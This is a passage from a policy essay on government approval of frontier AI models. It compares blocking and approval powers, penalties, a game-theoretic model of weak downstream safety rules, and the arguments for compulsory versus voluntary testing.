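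A power to block also differs from a requirement for approval. If regulators can only block a model, sales go ahead unless officials object in time, as under notification, so a developer may do better not to investigate a danger that officials have not noticed. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so the developer would need evidence to sell it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

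A high burden of proof can further weaken the government's power to block a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that a draft Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials would struggle to show that a danger was imminent if nobody had looked for it.

Amodei's November plan covers more of the development process. The government could block training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, an internal use that a review before release would miss. The AI Threat Prevention Act could also cover internal use, because it requires testing before a system is "used or deployed".

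The penalty for failing varies widely. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.02% of the $5 billion in the invented example. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit is $1.5 billion, much less than the $4.6 billion needed to deter a bluff at a 5% false-pass rate. Losing the European market could be a stronger deterrent than the fine. None of the state laws requires a developer to delay a model after a bad test, though the developer's own framework may.

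### Rules for companies that adapt a model

Many companies build products on models that somebody else trained. A regulator could make these downstream companies responsible for safety, on the grounds that they know how people will use the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak rule of this kind can make the product less safe.

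In their model, a general developer builds the technology and decides how safe to make it. A downstream company then improves it, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, while each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and have the same costs, the results are:

| | No rule | Downstream minimum of 0.49 | Minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 downstream |
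|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the general developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the downstream company | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| General developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Downstream company's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, both companies invest in safety because it brings in revenue. The downstream minimum allows the general developer to stop investing, since it knows the other company must make up the difference or give up its product. The downstream company does just enough to comply and earns almost nothing. With these numbers, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without regulation, by as much as a quarter in the worst case.

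Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. Each would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. A legal minimum removes that worry, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak downstream rule can backfire in every game of this simple form where the companies share revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

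The result depends on customers paying for safety. If the harm fell only on outsiders and safety brought in no revenue, neither company in the simple model would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak minimum could only help. The model also assumes that the regulator measures safety perfectly and always enforces the rule, so it doesn't cover false passes or bluffing. It is most relevant to ordinary product faults that customers notice, such as unreliable medical advice. For a danger such as help with biological weapons, the stronger reason to regulate the general developer is that it has the access and expertise to test the AI model, while Carpenter and Ezell point out that downstream companies often have neither.

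### Objections to compulsory approval

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that a government cannot certify an AI model as safe. A drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. Developers cannot eliminate false answers even with full access to their own models, so Lyons expects government approval to create a false sense of security.

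This is a good argument against a general certificate of safety, but it is less persuasive against tests for particular dangers. Lyons's own example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from general release after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Those tests did not have to predict everything the model might do to justify caution. A regulator could likewise approve a model for stated uses after testing for stated dangers, without calling it safe in every respect. Users might still infer more from the approval than the tests support.

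Lyons also objects that large companies can afford approval more easily than new ones. In the invented example, $20 million of tests is 0.4% of the earnings from a $5 billion model but 40% of those from a $50 million model. If a sound model has an 80% chance of passing and refusal is final, its developer will not apply unless approval is worth more than $25 million. Evidence from medical devices supports this concern, since inexperienced companies responded most strongly when the FDA reduced the cost of approval. A regulator can exempt models without dangerous abilities, or subsidise testing for small developers. Exempting companies based only on their size would be riskier, because a small company can also produce a dangerous model.

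Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on companies' concern for their reputations. Anthropic's decision, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a trial release, shows that a developer can act responsibly without a legal requirement, but one cautious decision is weak evidence of how a less careful competitor would behave. Lawsuits come after the injury, and limited liability makes them a weaker deterrent.

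A more modest alternative is voluntary testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposes that when a model has important new abilities, its developer should share it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. The government's cybersecurity agency could then help organisations prepare for any danger before the model's release. Developers might take part to avoid a public backlash or stricter rules later.

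Voluntary testing may encourage developers to be more candid. In the invented example, if a bad result can delay a model by three months, an extra test with a 10% chance of finding a problem costs the developer $125 million on average. A developer that controls the release date has less reason to avoid such a test or hide the result. Candor is particularly useful when others can reduce the danger, for example by fixing the software that a model has learned to attack.

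But the developers with the most to hide are also the most likely to stay out of a voluntary system. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories make a similar objection to voluntary commitments, which they say reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A compulsory system could preserve some of the candour by sparing developers the extra wait if they report a problem themselves, rather than have their model fail the regulator's test. In either case, they would have to repair the model before release.
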